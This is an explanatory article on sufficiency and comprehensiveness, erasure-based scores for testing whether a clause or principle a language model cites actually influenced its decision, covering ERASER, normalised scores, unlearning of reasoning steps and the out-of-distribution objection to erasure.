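# Sufficiency and comprehensiveness: testing whether a cited principle influenced a model's decision

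## Cited reasons, faithfulness and the two erasure scores

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are two scores for testing whether a stated reason influenced a language model's decision. Researchers in explainable language processing first applied them to highlighted passages. For example, a model labels a film review as negative and marks the words that supposedly led to that label. The researchers then delete those words, or everything else, and record how the model's confidence changes. The same procedure works on a policy rule or moral principle that a model cites as its reason.

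In content moderation, for example, a website might give a model its written policy and a user's post, and the model might answer "remove", citing clause A, which bans harassment. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model like this, which takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a decision with reasoning that developers can read to understand how the model reached it.

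The reasoning shows a developer which clause the model cited, but not whether that clause affected the decision. The model might have reacted to another clause, to a swear word it was trained to penalise, or to the dialect of the post, and then cited the clause that best fits a removal. To find out, someone has to change the policy and submit the same post again.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

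A rationale is the part of an input, or the stated reason, that a model or its developer offers to explain a decision. Clause A is the rationale in the moderation case. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model's decision depended on. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

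The difference matters most when people act on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because it gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

American credit law has a similar requirement. Lenders who refuse an application must state their principal reasons, and under the official interpretation of the rules, those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, read this as a legal requirement of faithfulness. Without such a requirement, a lender could give an innocuous reason for a refusal that was actually based on a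 protected characteristic.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. People cannot see whether an explanation matches a model's workings, and if they could, they would not need the explanation. Their ratings therefore measure plausibility. Even a measured benefit to users is weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights, although these do not reflect how the model decided. Similarly, a moderator's agreement that a post is harassment does not show whether clause A influenced the model's decision.

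Language models make the problem harder because they are good at writing plausible text. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) point out in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that a model's explanation can be coherent and persuasive without matching the reasoning behind its answer, and that nobody has a record of the true reasons to compare it with. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) add in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to information about how it reached the answer.

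Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies, so there will always be some input on which it departs from the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want measures of how faithful an explanation is, rather than a binary judgement. The two erasure scores suit this purpose because both are numbers on a scale.

### The two formulas

Erasure means deleting or replacing part of an input to see how the output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give rationales, turned it into two subtractions. Let *m*(input) be the model's confidence in its original decision, meaning the probability it assigns to that decision, when it receives a given input:

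comprehensiveness = *m*(full input) − *m*(input with the rationale deleted)

sufficiency = *m*(full input) − *m*(rationale alone)

A higher comprehensiveness score is better because it means that deleting the rationale lowered the model's confidence, so the decision depended on it. A lower sufficiency score is better because it means that the rationale alone kept the model's confidence nearly as high as before. The name "sufficiency" is easy to misread, since a low score means the rationale is sufficient. Some papers reverse the sign so that higher is better for both scores, and their figures need converting before they can be compared with those from the formula above.

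Both formulas use the model's confidence in its original decision, even if erasing text changes that decision. Suppose confidence in "remove" falls from 0.90 to 0.30 when clause A is erased, so the decision changes to "keep" with a confidence of 0.70. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Subtracting the confidence in the new decision would give 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 and greatly understate the effect.

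Either score can be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when the model becomes more confident after the rationale is removed, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive if the rationale really was the reason for the decision. This could happen with a policy if the cited clause contains an exception, perhaps for satire, that had lowered the model's confidence in taking the post down. Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the full input, as when the other clauses contain reasons to leave the post up. For one method of choosing rationales, DeYoung and colleagues report an average sufficiency of −0.154 on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages.

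An invented example shows how to calculate the two scores for a cited clause. The tester edits only the policy and keeps the post in place, because without a post the model has nothing to decide.

| What the model receives | Confidence in "remove" |
|---|---|
| The post and the whole policy | 0.90 |
| The post and the policy with clause A deleted | 0.80 |
| The post and clause A as the only clause | 0.85 |

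Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Clause A is enough to support the decision but hardly needed for it.

Deleting clause A leaves only the other clauses of the policy, so the comprehensiveness of A is also the sufficiency score of all the other clauses together. A low value can therefore mean that another clause was enough to support the same decision, such as a clause B against hate speech that covers the same post.

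A tester should compare the low sufficiency score with the model's confidence when it sees the post and no policy. If the model still puts 0.84 on "remove", clause A adds only 0.01, and nearly all the confidence comes from the post and the model's training. Neither formula includes this comparison, so it requires a separate run with an empty policy.

### Four combinations of high and low scores

"Removed under clause A" can mean that the decision depended on clause A or that clause A is adequate ground for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues observe that a rationale alone does not show which is meant. Comprehensiveness tests dependence and sufficiency tests adequate support, so the two scores can differ on which of two explanations is more faithful. The table shows how to interpret them together, again with invented numbers and a starting confidence of 0.90.

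| Clause A deleted | Clause A alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.60 (high) | 0.02 (low) | Needed and enough |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 (low) | 0.05 (low) | Enough but hardly needed |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.55 (high) | 0.50 (high) | Needed but not enough |
| 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.02 (low) | 0.60 (high) | Neither needed nor enough |

A citation is best supported when the cited clause is both necessary and sufficient for the decision. A clause that is necessary but not sufficient usually works together with another. For example, clause A might ban abuse of protected groups while clause B lists the groups. Deleting A removes the ban, and keeping only A removes the list, so the model's confidence falls in both tests. Citing only A is then accurate but incomplete.

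A clause is neither necessary nor sufficient if the model still chooses removal when given the rest of the policy without it, but not when given the clause alone. The model may have cited such a clause only because it sounds fitting.

Cases where clauses work together also conflict with an assumption behind erasure. Jacovi and Goldberg report, without endorsing it, researchers' assumption that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Independence routinely fails in policies, because definitions, rules and exceptions depend on one another.

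The formulas don't define what counts as a high score. For comparison, DeYoung and colleagues reported the scores of randomly chosen words beside those of real rationales. For a policy, a similar baseline would come from deleting an uncited clause of similar length. If that also lowers the model's confidence by 0.10, a comprehensiveness of 0.10 for clause A is no evidence that A in particular mattered. Part of the drop may come from the edit itself, since a policy with a missing clause may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

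### Three places a principle can be

The calculation for clause A was easy because the clause was text that the tester could remove. A principle that a model cites may be in the input, in reasoning the model writes before it answers, or only in what the model learned during training.

The two scores are easiest to compute when the cited principle is in the model's input, as when a moderation model rereads its policy with every post. The tester deletes the cited clause to measure comprehensiveness, and everything except the clause to measure sufficiency. But the model may already know a similar rule. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that language models can still predict a text's sentiment after all the words that express sentiment are removed. Likewise, a model trained on thousands of rules against harassment may keep enforcing one after the tester deletes it.

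Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains how a policy can appear in this reasoning without being in the prompt. OpenAI placed the relevant policy text in the model's instructions, collected the resulting reasoning and answers, removed the policy text from those examples and trained the model on the rest. The model learned to recall the policy without being shown it. In OpenAI's illustration, a user uses a simple cipher to ask for a payment method that the police cannot trace. The model decodes the request, writes that the policy disallows it, and refuses.

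In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) test reasoning of this kind by interfering with it. They cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake into it, or replace it with filler such as rows of dots, then measure how far the probability of the original answer drops. This drop is calculated with the same form of subtraction as comprehensiveness, and a larger drop counts as greater faithfulness. They also paraphrase the reasoning, which should leave the answer unchanged because the meaning is the same.

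These tests depend on order, because reasoning can influence only an answer that comes after it. If a model writes "remove" and then cites clause A, deleting the citation cannot change the decision.

A principle may be present **only in what the model learned**. Older moderation classifiers work this way. People label thousands of examples according to a policy, and the classifier learns from patterns in the labels; in OpenAI's words, it "never actually sees the safety policy". OpenAI describes two widespread methods of training chatbots in similar terms: reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of answers guide the training, and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. Both use the written rules to produce training labels but don't show the rules to the model being trained. A chatbot that declines a request as "unfair",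 when its prompt contains no text about fairness, may be drawing on a principle it learned this way, in which case the input contains no statement of the principle to delete.

Deleting the word "unfair" from the chatbot's reasoning does not solve the problem. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, point out that erasing a step from the text leaves the knowledge in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so the model may reconstruct the step. Text edits measure what the researchers call contextual faithfulness. Parametric faithfulness is whether the written reasoning matches what the parameters contain, and testing it requires changing the parameters.

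Their method splits a written chain of thought into sentences. For each sentence, they retrain a copy of the model to make that sentence less probable, changing only a set of layers that earlier research had linked to stored facts. They check that the copy still gives the same answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset and still does about as well on a test of general knowledge. Then they ask the copy the original question without any written reasoning and subtract its confidence in the original answer from the unaltered model's. This measure is close to comprehensiveness, except that it erases the reason from the model instead of the text.

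Tutek and colleagues tried this on four small models. When the larger of the two Llama models answered difficult school science questions, unlearning at least one sentence changed the answer in about 40% of cases, while inserting a mistake into the written reasoning changed it in about 16%. With Phi-3 on questions that need several steps of inference, inserting mistakes changed more answers than unlearning did (50% compared with 22%). People's ratings of how well a sentence supported the answer correlated only weakly with its measured influence (0.15).

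When a model gives the same answer after unlearning, the result is hard to interpret. Tutek and colleagues give three possible readings: the procedure failed to reach the real reasoning, the model had several valid routes to the answer and losing one made little difference, or the explanation was unfaithful. They therefore treat their percentages as a lower bound on how often the reasoning was faithful. Sun and colleagues add that unlearning reaches only knowledge stated in the reasoning. If a model removed a post because of its dialect but never mentioned dialect, this test would leave that influence in place. The two kinds of test can also reach different conclusions about the same reasoning.

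Moral principles are probably harder to unlearn than the knowledge in these experiments. Tutek and colleagues chose their tasks partly because facts are easier to erase than, for example, skill at arithmetic. Fairness affects many judgements, so a copy retrained to forget it might differ from the original in so many ways that a changed decision would be weak evidence that fairness had influenced the original one. Unlearning also requires access to the parameters, which companies with closed models rarely give to outsiders. It can imitate only the comprehensiveness test, because sufficiency would require a model that had kept one principle and lost everything else it had learned, including the ability to read the post.

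## The case for erasing a reason and measuring the change

Deleting a clause from a prompt is much easier than removing a principle from a model's parameters. The tester only has to submit edited inputs to the model that made the original decision and read its confidence. Shanklin and colleagues group both scores with evaluations that change only the model's input, and distinguish them from methods that retrain the model. Keeping the model fixed is a clear advantage for an auditor investigating why a website's moderation model removed a post, because a retrained copy would provide evidence about a different model.

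Erasure also tests individual decisions. A moderation model may apply its harassment clause correctly to thousands of posts and still remove one because of a swear word. Submitting that post again without the clause gives evidence about why the model removed it, which its author would need for an appeal.

The main alternatives to erasure are to ask people whether the explanation looks right, or to ask the model to explain itself further. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) also raises the earlier objection to human ratings, in the context of chains of thought. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) rejects further self-explanation as circular. Erasure relies on neither human ratings nor self-explanation, because its evidence is a change in the model's output.

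Erasing a reason and measuring the change can separate what a model relied on from what persuades a reader. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) ran the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests on words that people had highlighted as reasons for a label. One Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, but the annotator had highlighted only one. Most readers would accept that insult as the reason for labelling the comment an attack, yet deleting it lowered the model's confidence by only 0.001 because the other insult was still there. In another case, the model had to decide whether a sentence about a man sitting on a couch contradicts one about a man "laying down" on it. The two highlighted verbs are enough for a person to see the contradiction, but when the model received only those verbs, its confidence fell by 0.998.

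### From contrast examples to ERASER

The deletion idea began as a training technique. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, wanted to teach a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones with fewer examples. One of them went through 1,800 reviews and highlighted the phrases that would most persuade someone to see the film or avoid it. From each review they made several contrast examples, which were copies with one highlighted phrase deleted. They reasoned that a correct classifier should be less sure of its label for the copy than for the original, and added this to the training as a constraint:

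score(original review) − score(contrast example) ≥ µ

The score is how strongly the classifier favours the correct label, and µ is the smallest gap the researchers wanted. Training could violate the constraint for some reviews, but with a penalty. With 1,600 training reviews, the contrast examples raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

Zaidan and colleagues also trained one classifier on reviews with the highlighted phrases removed and another on the phrases alone. Both did worse than a classifier trained on whole reviews, and the one trained on the phrases alone did worst. The phrases contained much of the useful evidence, but the rest of the text mattered too.

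The left side of the constraint is the same subtraction as comprehensiveness. In 2007, people supplied the reasons and training adjusted the model to fit them. DeYoung and colleagues adopted contrast examples for ERASER, but had the model supply the reasons, so that a tester could measure whether its confidence depends on them without changing the model. DeYoung and colleagues took the pairing of comprehensiveness with sufficiency from 2019 work by Yu and colleagues.

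ERASER has seven datasets, including film reviews, reports of clinical trials and claims to check against Wikipedia, in which people have highlighted the reasons for each answer. Some of the models in the benchmark first select a passage and then pass only that passage to a second component, which makes the decision. DeYoung and colleagues regard these passages as faithful rationales by construction, because the second component receives nothing else. They use the erasure scores for models that process the whole text and then give every token (a word or piece of a word) an importance score.

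### Turning importance scores into a rationale

A list of importance scores has no cutoff for the rationale, so DeYoung and colleagues rank the tokens and keep the top *k*, where *k* is the average length of the human highlights in that dataset. In the film reviews, for example, Carton and colleagues counted an average of about 82 highlighted words out of 774. The test would delete roughly the 82 highest-ranked words to measure comprehensiveness, or keep only those words to measure sufficiency.

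Any single cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, so ERASER also averages over five: the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. For comprehensiveness, the average is

(1 / (|B| + 1)) × Σ [*m*(full input) − *m*(input without the top tokens up to level *k*)]

where |B| is the number of levels and the sum runs from *k* = 0 to |B|. At level zero the tester deletes nothing and the drop is zero, so five levels give six terms. Suppose deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% lowers a model's confidence by 0.02, 0.10, 0.22, 0.41 and 0.60. The total is 1.35, and the averaged comprehensiveness is 1.35 / 6 = 0.225. Averaged sufficiency works in the same way, except that the tester keeps the top tokens and deletes the others.

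The name for this average, "area over the perturbation curve", comes from image classification, where researchers deleted regions of a picture in order of importance. On a graph of the model's confidence against the amount deleted, a faster fall leaves a larger area above the curve. The average is therefore higher when a ranking puts the most influential tokens first.

Fixing the amount of text also prevents a rationale from scoring well just because it is long. A rationale that includes the entire input always has a perfect sufficiency score of zero, because nothing is removed. A model that cited the whole policy for every removal would therefore pass the deletion test every time. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) formalizes this point and gives a stricter definition, under which a rationale must support the same decision in every possible input that contains it, not only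 in shortened versions of the original. Testers should note how much of the policy a citation covers and compare that citation with others of similar length.

### Results on seven datasets

DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways to score each token's importance. Attention uses the weights the model computes as it combines information from different tokens. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results. The random baseline gives each token a random score, averaged over ten runs. In the table, agreement with people measures how well a ranking places human-highlighted words near the top, with a maximum of 1. Comprehensiveness is the average over the five levels.

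| Dataset | Agreement with people: attention | Agreement with people: LIME | Comprehensiveness: attention | Comprehensiveness: LIME | Comprehensiveness: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 0.506 | 0.014 | −0.002 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.525 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
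| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

On e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.437, compared with 0.081 for random scores. Attention matched the human highlights better than LIME did on five of the seven datasets, but its comprehensiveness was lower on all seven. On e-SNLI, attention's sufficiency was worse than that of random scores (0.583 compared with 0.487, where lower is better). If DeYoung and colleagues had measured only agreement with people, attention would often have looked like the better explanation.

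The first two rows add little, because the models there performed poorly and all the comprehensiveness scores are close to zero. That leaves three datasets on which attention looked more convincing than LIME but clearly did worse in the deletion test. LIME may have an advantage in this test because it also alters the input to choose important words. But a third method, which uses gradients to measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token, also had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, so attention's low scores do not depend on the comparison with LIME.

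The models were small classifiers from before 2020, so their scores can't tell us how current language models behave. The results are still useful because they show that an explanation can agree with people yet do badly when a tester deletes the words it points to.

DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that the two scores were the best metrics for faithfulness. They considered how to measure faithfulness an open question, which was partly why they released the test data. They called their public ranking a "results board" because they did not want to favour any one measure.

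### Random baselines and normalised scores

A comprehensiveness of 0.10 can be a good score for one model and a poor one for another. Carton and colleagues tested the same human highlights on four kinds of model, from logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to RoBERTa, a neural language model. RoBERTa was generally the most accurate, but on five of six datasets the highlights were less sufficient for it than for logistic regression or another simple model. Since every model got the same highlights, these differences came from the models. RoBERTa's scores also kept fluctuating during training after its accuracy had levelled off.

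A model's default answer can make a sufficiency score misleadingly good. Carton and colleagues describe a classifier for personal attacks that answers "no attack" even when it receives no text. For a harmless comment, the annotator highlighted nothing, and this empty rationale had a nearly perfect sufficiency score of 0.029 only because the model would have given that answer anyway.

Their solution is to compare each score with the null difference, which is how far confidence falls when the model receives an empty input:

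null difference = *m*(full input) − *m*(empty input)

normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

normalised sufficiency = sufficiency / null difference

Carton and colleagues report sufficiency as one minus this last figure, so higher is better, and limit both results to between 0 and 1. In the form given here, a normalised sufficiency of 0 means the rationale did as well as the full input, and 1 means it did no better than an empty input.

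Suppose deleting clause A lowers the confidence of two moderation models by 0.30 each. Deleting the whole policy lowers the first model's confidence by 0.80 and the second's by 0.32. Normalised comprehensiveness is 0.38 for the first model and 0.94 for the second. The raw scores are equal, but clause A accounts for nearly all of the policy's effect on the second model and less than half of its effect on the first.

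Normalising also quantifies the problem in the earlier example, where confidence in "remove" was 0.84 with no policy and only 0.85 with clause A alone. The whole policy gave 0.90, so the null difference is 0.06 and normalised sufficiency is 0.05 / 0.06 = 0.83, which is poor. Comprehensiveness was 0.10, larger than the null difference, which would mean that deleting clause A had more effect than deleting the entire policy. Carton and colleagues assume that this should rarely happen by much, and they cap such results at 1. It is quite possible with a policy, though, because some clauses give reasons to leave a post up. A tester should look at the raw figures before applying the cap, and should distrust normalised scores when the null difference is small, since a change of 0.01 in confidence can then change them a lot.

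Decisions to leave a post up are especially hard to test. If a policy contains only prohibitions, deleting some of them will rarely turn "keep" into "remove", so almost any clause will appear sufficient for "keep". *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* describes a similar problem in graph classification. Deleting parts of a network without loops never creates a loop, so any single point passes as a sufficient explanation of "no loops". Normalising reveals the problem but doesn't solve it, because an empty policy also leads to "keep" and the null difference is close to zero.

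In Carton and colleagues' data, normalising showed that the highlights for harmless comments were barely more informative than no highlights. Normalising also removed a difference in FEVER, where deleting evidence had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones. A similar difference between positive and negative film reviews remained, so the model's default answer could not explain it.

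The random baseline separately tests whether the chosen words matter more than other words. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained models on one kind of review and tested them on others. They found that faithfulness scores often rose on the unfamiliar reviews, where they had expected a drop. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, the normalised comprehensiveness of an attribution method called DeepLift was 0.16 on Yelp, 0.21 on short film reviews and 0.23 on longer ones. Random scores also rose, from 0.12 to 0.17 and 0.19. DeepLift beat the random baseline by 0.04 each time, so its explanations had not improved. In another pairing of training and test reviews, attention scored 0.22, below the random baseline's 0.27. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using an attribution method on unfamiliar data only if it beats the random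 baseline.

Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, used both corrections to compare models. They normalised each score and divided it by the score for random importance, so a value above 1 is better than chance. On French tasks, comprehensiveness averaged 1.51 for a French version of RoBERTa and 1.055, barely better than chance, for the multilingual model XLM-R, although XLM-R was slightly more accurate (85.1% compared with 82.2%). Multilingual BERT scored higher than French BERT, so the result does not support a general rule about multilingual models.

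### From words to clauses

Both formulas allow the deleted text to be longer than a word. Zaidan and colleagues deleted whole phrases, and Rezaee and colleagues argue for whole sentences, on the grounds that a single token is ambiguous while a sentence expresses a complete thought. Deleting larger units also leaves the remaining text easier to read. Zaidan and colleagues warned in 2007 that deleting phrases could leave ungrammatical sentences, and suggested replacing each deleted word with a mask token, a placeholder that the model treats as an unknown word. A policy usually needs no such repair when one complete clause is deleted.

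Some of ERASER's steps are unnecessary when a model cites a clause. A citation such as "clause A" already marks where the rationale begins and ends, so the tester doesn't need to set a cutoff for importance scores or average over several cutoffs. The three runs in the earlier example, plus one with no policy, are enough to test one cited clause. If a model ranks several clauses by importance, the tester can delete them one after another in that order, and averaging becomes useful again.

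*Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?* (Ahmed, 2026) applied the comprehensiveness formula to clauses in descriptions of patients' symptoms. The model, Clef-Flash, gives each of 24 diseases a probability. For one description, it gave psoriasis a probability of more than 99.99%. Deleting the clause about dry, silvery scales reduced this to 0.12%, and the model switched to impetigo, a skin infection. Deleting any other clause changed the probability of psoriasis by less than 0.001 percentage points. If the model had cited the scales as its reason, this result would have strongly supported the citation.

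In two descriptions with several symptoms, deleting a single symptom moved the model's confidence by at most 0.02 points. The remaining symptoms were probably enough for the diagnosis, just as one policy clause may be enough when two cover the same post. Deleting clauses in pairs or larger groups would help test this explanation. Ahmed tested only four descriptions, all written for the purpose, so they illustrate the method but cannot show how often a model depends on one clause. Deleting a symptom also differs from deleting a policy clause because it changes the facts of the case rather than the standard the model should apply to them.

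Both formulas need the probability of a decision, but a company's hosted model may not provide probabilities, and a model that writes a paragraph doesn't make a single decision. Rezaee and colleagues adapt the scores for such cases. They choose a sentence from the model's response, submit the prompt again with only the selected prompt sentences, and use a separate language tool to check whether the new response still implies the chosen sentence. They then repeat the test with those prompt sentences deleted and the rest kept. Their comprehensiveness score measures how much of the original meaning remains after the deletion, so lower is better, the opposite of the ERASER score. A tester could use the same procedure to check whether a written warning to a user keeps its main point when clause A is deleted from the policy.

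### Current use and the assumption behind it

Researchers still rely on both scores. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), describes them as the common way to test the faithfulness of highlighted text, and cites 2025 work by Edin and colleagues that normalises the averaged scores for comparison across models. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) uses them in hate speech detection and lists their not requiring human rationales as a feature, which is useful because annotators can disagree about which words make a post hateful. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* applies the sufficiency test to a model's internal activations, setting them to zero and restoring only selected features. Zhao and Aletras (2023) report in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* that when Chan and colleagues compared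 faithfulness metrics in 2022, sufficiency and comprehensiveness were the most effective at telling real attribution methods from random ones.

Sun is more cautious about what a good score means. In one study in the thesis, highlighted words scored well for faithfulness but were not necessarily a good guide to whether the model had used the documents supplied with a question. Sun recommends treating the two scores as specific diagnostic tests and considering them alongside other properties of an explanation.

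The main reason for caution is that the tester wants to know how the model reached its decision on the full input, but the second number in each formula comes from shortened text. The difference shows what the model relied on only if the model handles both texts in much the same way, an assumption that is easy to overlook. Zhao and Aletras consider this unlikely when the deletion leaves text unlike anything in the model's training data, and they propose a softer form of erasure that blanks out parts of each token's numerical representation. Carton and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own results. When a model performs differently on shortened text, they cannot tell how much of the change comes from the missing information and how much from the unfamiliar form of the input.

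## The objection that models were never trained on erased inputs

Researchers call this doubt about shortened text the out-of-distribution problem. An out-of-distribution input is unlike those in a model's training data, such as a film review with its most important words missing, and the model may respond to it erratically. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) raised this as a general objection to erasure in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* and measured how large the problem can be.

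Hooker and colleagues' evidence came from image classification, where a ResNet-50 network labelled 76.68% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new copies of the network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so the remaining pixels still contained enough information for most of the answers. Lost information had to account for only about 13 of the roughly 76 points by which the original network's accuracy fell.

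If a model cites clause A of a moderation policy, which bans harassment, and its confidence falls when clause A is deleted, the drop supports the citation only if it happens because the ban is missing, not because the policy now starts at clause B.

### The reply for a fixed model

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reply that there is no such ambiguity for a single trained model. If the tester replaces part of the input and the prediction changes, the replacement caused the change. Training on altered inputs would have produced a different model.

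Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only 4 of which contained any signal about the answer, and fitted a linear model. They deleted the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that had no signal. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, which made this bad ranking look good. Models retrained after each deletion kept their accuracy until all 12 were gone. Hooker and colleagues take this as evidence that testers need to retrain.

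However, in their formula for the data, the same random noise affects all 16 features. A model fitted to all of them can use the 12 that carry no signal to estimate the noise and subtract it. The original model therefore depended on those features, although a new model could work without them. The reply is right that retraining shows which information the task requires, whereas faithfulness is about what a particular model used.

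It does not fully answer the objection, though, because deleting clause A both removes the ban and leaves a damaged policy, and an auditor wants to know only the effect of the ban.

Hase and colleagues add a stronger argument against unfamiliar inputs. People expect an importance score to reflect what a model has learned to treat as evidence, but little of what it has learned applies to an input unlike anything in its training data. Its output on such an input depends heavily on the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples, and on the model's prior, meaning its tendencies before it learns from any data. Hase and colleagues call scores computed on these inputs "socially misaligned", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that communicate something different from what people take them to mean.

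Their example is a classifier trained on a dictionary of single words, each labelled positive or negative. To test how much a word matters, the tester replaces it with a mask token. Every input is one word long, so every test input becomes the same lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data. Suppose two copies of this classifier, trained with different seeds, both give "dreadful" a 0.95 probability of being negative. Given the mask token, one copy happens to put 0.30 on "negative" and the other 0.80. The comprehensiveness of "dreadful" is 0.65 for one copy and 0.15 for the other, although both learned the same thing about the word. (The numbers are invented.)

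This argument is weaker when the erased input still looks ordinary. A general-purpose language model has presumably been trained on many policies of different lengths, so a policy with one clause neatly removed should still resemble its training data. The argument is stronger for a moderation model trained with the same policy in every example, which is closer to the word classifier.

### What to put in place of the erased text

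Both formulas depend on a replacement function, the rule for what takes the place of erased text. Hase and colleagues compared five of these functions on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models. They trained ten copies of each model on two datasets, one of film review sentences and one of sentence pairs, then erased a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy. They erased the same tokens for every function, so any difference in accuracy between functions came from the replacement.

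| Replacement function | What happens to an erased token | Accuracy on erased text |
|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | It stays in place, but the model cannot draw on it | One of the two best |
| Mask token | A placeholder takes its place | One of the two best |
| Slicing out | It disappears and the text closes up | Up to 4.72 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, film reviews) |
| Zero vector | Zeros replace its numerical representation | Up to 10.45 points below the mask token (BERT, film reviews) |
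| Marginalising | Another model suggests plausible words, and the tester combines the predictions | Regularly more than 10 points below the best |

The ranking does not hold for chatbots. BERT and RoBERTa learned to handle mask tokens in their initial training, but models that write text one token at a time usually did not. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested this on GPT-2, an early model of that kind. They kept the words that attention ranked highest, erased the rest, and checked how often the kept words preserved the model's prediction better than an equal number of random words. The kept words did better 59.8% of the time when they deleted the other words, but 12.9% of the time when they replaced them with a symbol for unknown words.

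Their main experiment compared deleting words with replacing them with words from other examples, after excluding words that would give away the answer. It covered seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets. The table shows win rates for the words ranked in the top 20% by attention. A win rate of 50% is no better than chance.

| Model and task | Deletion | Filling with other words |
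|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, the same explanations look good with one replacement function and worse than chance with the other. Basu and Chakraborty count a win rate above 55% as positive evidence, and by that standard the verdict depended on the replacement function for 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. They recommend using at least two replacement functions and treating any disagreement as uncertainty about the explanation. When the functions agree, as they do for Qwen 2.5, the evidence is stronger.

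*Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates another weakness of deletion with two sentences that differ only in their last word, "good" or "bad". Without that word the sentences are identical, so the model has to classify them the same way. If it calls the shortened sentence positive, deletion changes the verdict on the "bad" sentence but not on the "good" one. An explanation that cites "good" then seems to fail, even if that word was just as important as "bad". Ge and colleagues prefer to substitute a different value for the cited feature. With a policy, that would mean rewriting clause A to permit harassment.

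### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' own solution is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Rank the features of every training and test example by importance, using the explanation method under test.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked features, such as 10% or 50%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered training data. Hooker and colleagues trained five for each version of the data to average out random variation.
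4. Measure accuracy on the altered test data, and compare it with the result of removing the same share of features at random.

The new models have learned from altered examples, so the altered test data are no longer unfamiliar to them. If their accuracy falls further than it does when features are removed at random, the ranking found informative features. Several popular methods failed this comparison on three image datasets.

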